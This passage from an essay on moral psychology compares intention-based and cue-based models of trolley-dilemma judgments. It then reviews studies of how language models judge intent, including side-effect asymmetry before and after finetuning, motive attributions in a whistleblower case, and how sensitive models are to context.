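The squared correlations suggest that the intention model explained about 88% of the variation and the cue-based model about 50%. But the comparison somewhat exaggerates the importance of intention for moral judgment. Besides judgments of whether the act was permissible, the data included answers about what the agent intended and valued, which a model built around intentions has an advantage in predicting. The cue-based model also combined its features in a simple way, and a more flexible version might have done better.

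The cue-based model isn't an outcome-only norm either, since it takes into account whether the agent threw the switch. Both models are trace-based norms, provided that the trace includes the available options and facts such as who is whose brother. The intention model infers the intention from visible events, so it still calculates its verdict from those events. It can do well in these experiments because the participants had to infer what Hank was thinking from the same information. If two stories described identical events but stated that one Hank hoped to save five people and the other hoped to kill one, the model would have to give both the same verdict unless its input included the stated intentions.

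The model is also built on the assumption that most agents mean well, which participants seemed to share. This makes its inferences about intent right most of the time, but wrong about the rare person who uses a runaway train to kill an enemy.

### What language models learn about intent

Researchers have also tested large language models on moral stories. These models learn to predict text from human writing, then receive further training to answer questions helpfully. The tests can show how much of the human pattern a system can pick up from people's descriptions of motives and from its later training. They don't show what could be learned from outcomes alone, because the training text is full of phrases such as "on purpose" and "by accident", and most test stories include what the agent knew.

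Language models can reproduce the contrast between Switch and Footbridge. In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025), models treated pulling a lever differently from pushing a man off a bridge, citing intention, rights and the wrong of using a person as an instrument. Gemini, however, applied the same numerical reasoning to both. Since language models have no bodily reluctance to push anyone, the paper attributes the contrast to what they have learned about how human cultures describe such acts, perhaps strengthened by safety training. The models also explain their judgments fluently, while people often can't say why they judge the cases differently.

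A preference for avoiding direct harm also appears in *CORDA* (Singh, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a test of ten fairly small models on 90 dilemmas. Without special instructions, nine of the ten put avoiding direct personal harm ahead of reducing total harm. Singh and colleagues then told the models to follow lists of priorities. One list, an outcome-only norm, minimized harm to humans, then to animals, then to robots. Another put a ban on direct physical harm first, which makes it a trace-based norm. The models generally scored higher on the second list, mostly 0.87 to 0.99, compared with 0.72 to 0.93 on the first.

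Singh and colleagues warn, however, that scores on different lists aren't strictly comparable, because the lists contain different kinds of rules. The scoring also counts a refusal to answer as a decision to do nothing, so a model that refuses to discuss pushing a man off a bridge gets the same score as one that answers that it would not push him.

Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025), in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested language models for the side-effect asymmetry. Each of their 80 stories described someone who knew an action would have a good or bad side effect and didn't care. In one, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing it will kill babies. The models rated how intentional each side effect was from 0 to 10. The table shows how much higher they rated harmful side effects than helpful ones, before and after finetuning.

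| Model | After learning to predict text | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.06 | 1.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.24 | 1.60 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.51 | 3.83 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.39 | 6.07 |

In an earlier study, the gap between people's ratings for harm and help was 3.15, although the study had only 22 participants, who read a quarter of the stories. After further training, the models' gap ranged from half that figure to nearly twice it, so they had learned the direction of the human asymmetry better than its size. Before that training, their average ratings for both harm and help stayed near the middle, between about 3.5 and 5.6. Raimondi and colleagues conclude that further training brings out an asymmetry that was only latent in the text. The early versions may also have had trouble with the task itself, since a system trained only to continue text doesn't reliably answer questions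 on a scale.

Similar verdicts can also hide different views of the agent's motives. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026), people and five models judged a doctor who learns of fraudulent billing and either stays silent or reports it. Both groups generally thought better of the doctor's character when the doctor reported it, but they differed when rating the doctor's motives on a six-point scale. The table shows how much reporting the fraud changed each rating.

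| Rating | People | Five language models |
|---|---|---|
| Good moral character | +1.23 | +0.62 to +2.61 |
| Wants to help others | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
| Wants to harm a colleague | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

People saw the doctor who blew the whistle as dutiful but somewhat hostile, and no more helpful than one who kept quiet. The models rated the whistleblower as much more eager to help. In four of the five models, hostile motives were also less closely related to judgments of character than among people. A model could therefore match people's verdicts on this whistleblower and still differ from them on one whose hostility was more obvious.

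Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, found a similar mismatch when they changed the circumstances of a dilemma. They asked 22 models whether someone should break a moral rule, for example by killing a gang leader to save hostages. They then added a reminder of the benefits, a vivid description of suffering, or a family relationship between the agent and the victims. These changes also shifted the answers of 132 people surveyed, but by different amounts. The family relationship raised people's support for breaking the rule by 12 percentage points and the reminder of benefits raised it by 8, whereas most models responded most strongly to the benefits.

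GPT-4o Mini agreed with people on 65% of the original dilemmas, but when the dilemmas were changed, the shifts in its verdicts correlated only moderately with the shifts in people's (0.28 to 0.50, depending on the change). A version of Mistral 7B agreed with people on only 35% of the originals, yet its shifts in response to vivid suffering correlated more strongly with theirs (0.61). The human comparison used only 20 dilemmas, so correlations below about 0.45 could easily be due to chance. A larger study that changed only the agent's belief, desire or plan would show more directly whether language models adjust their verdicts to intent as people do.
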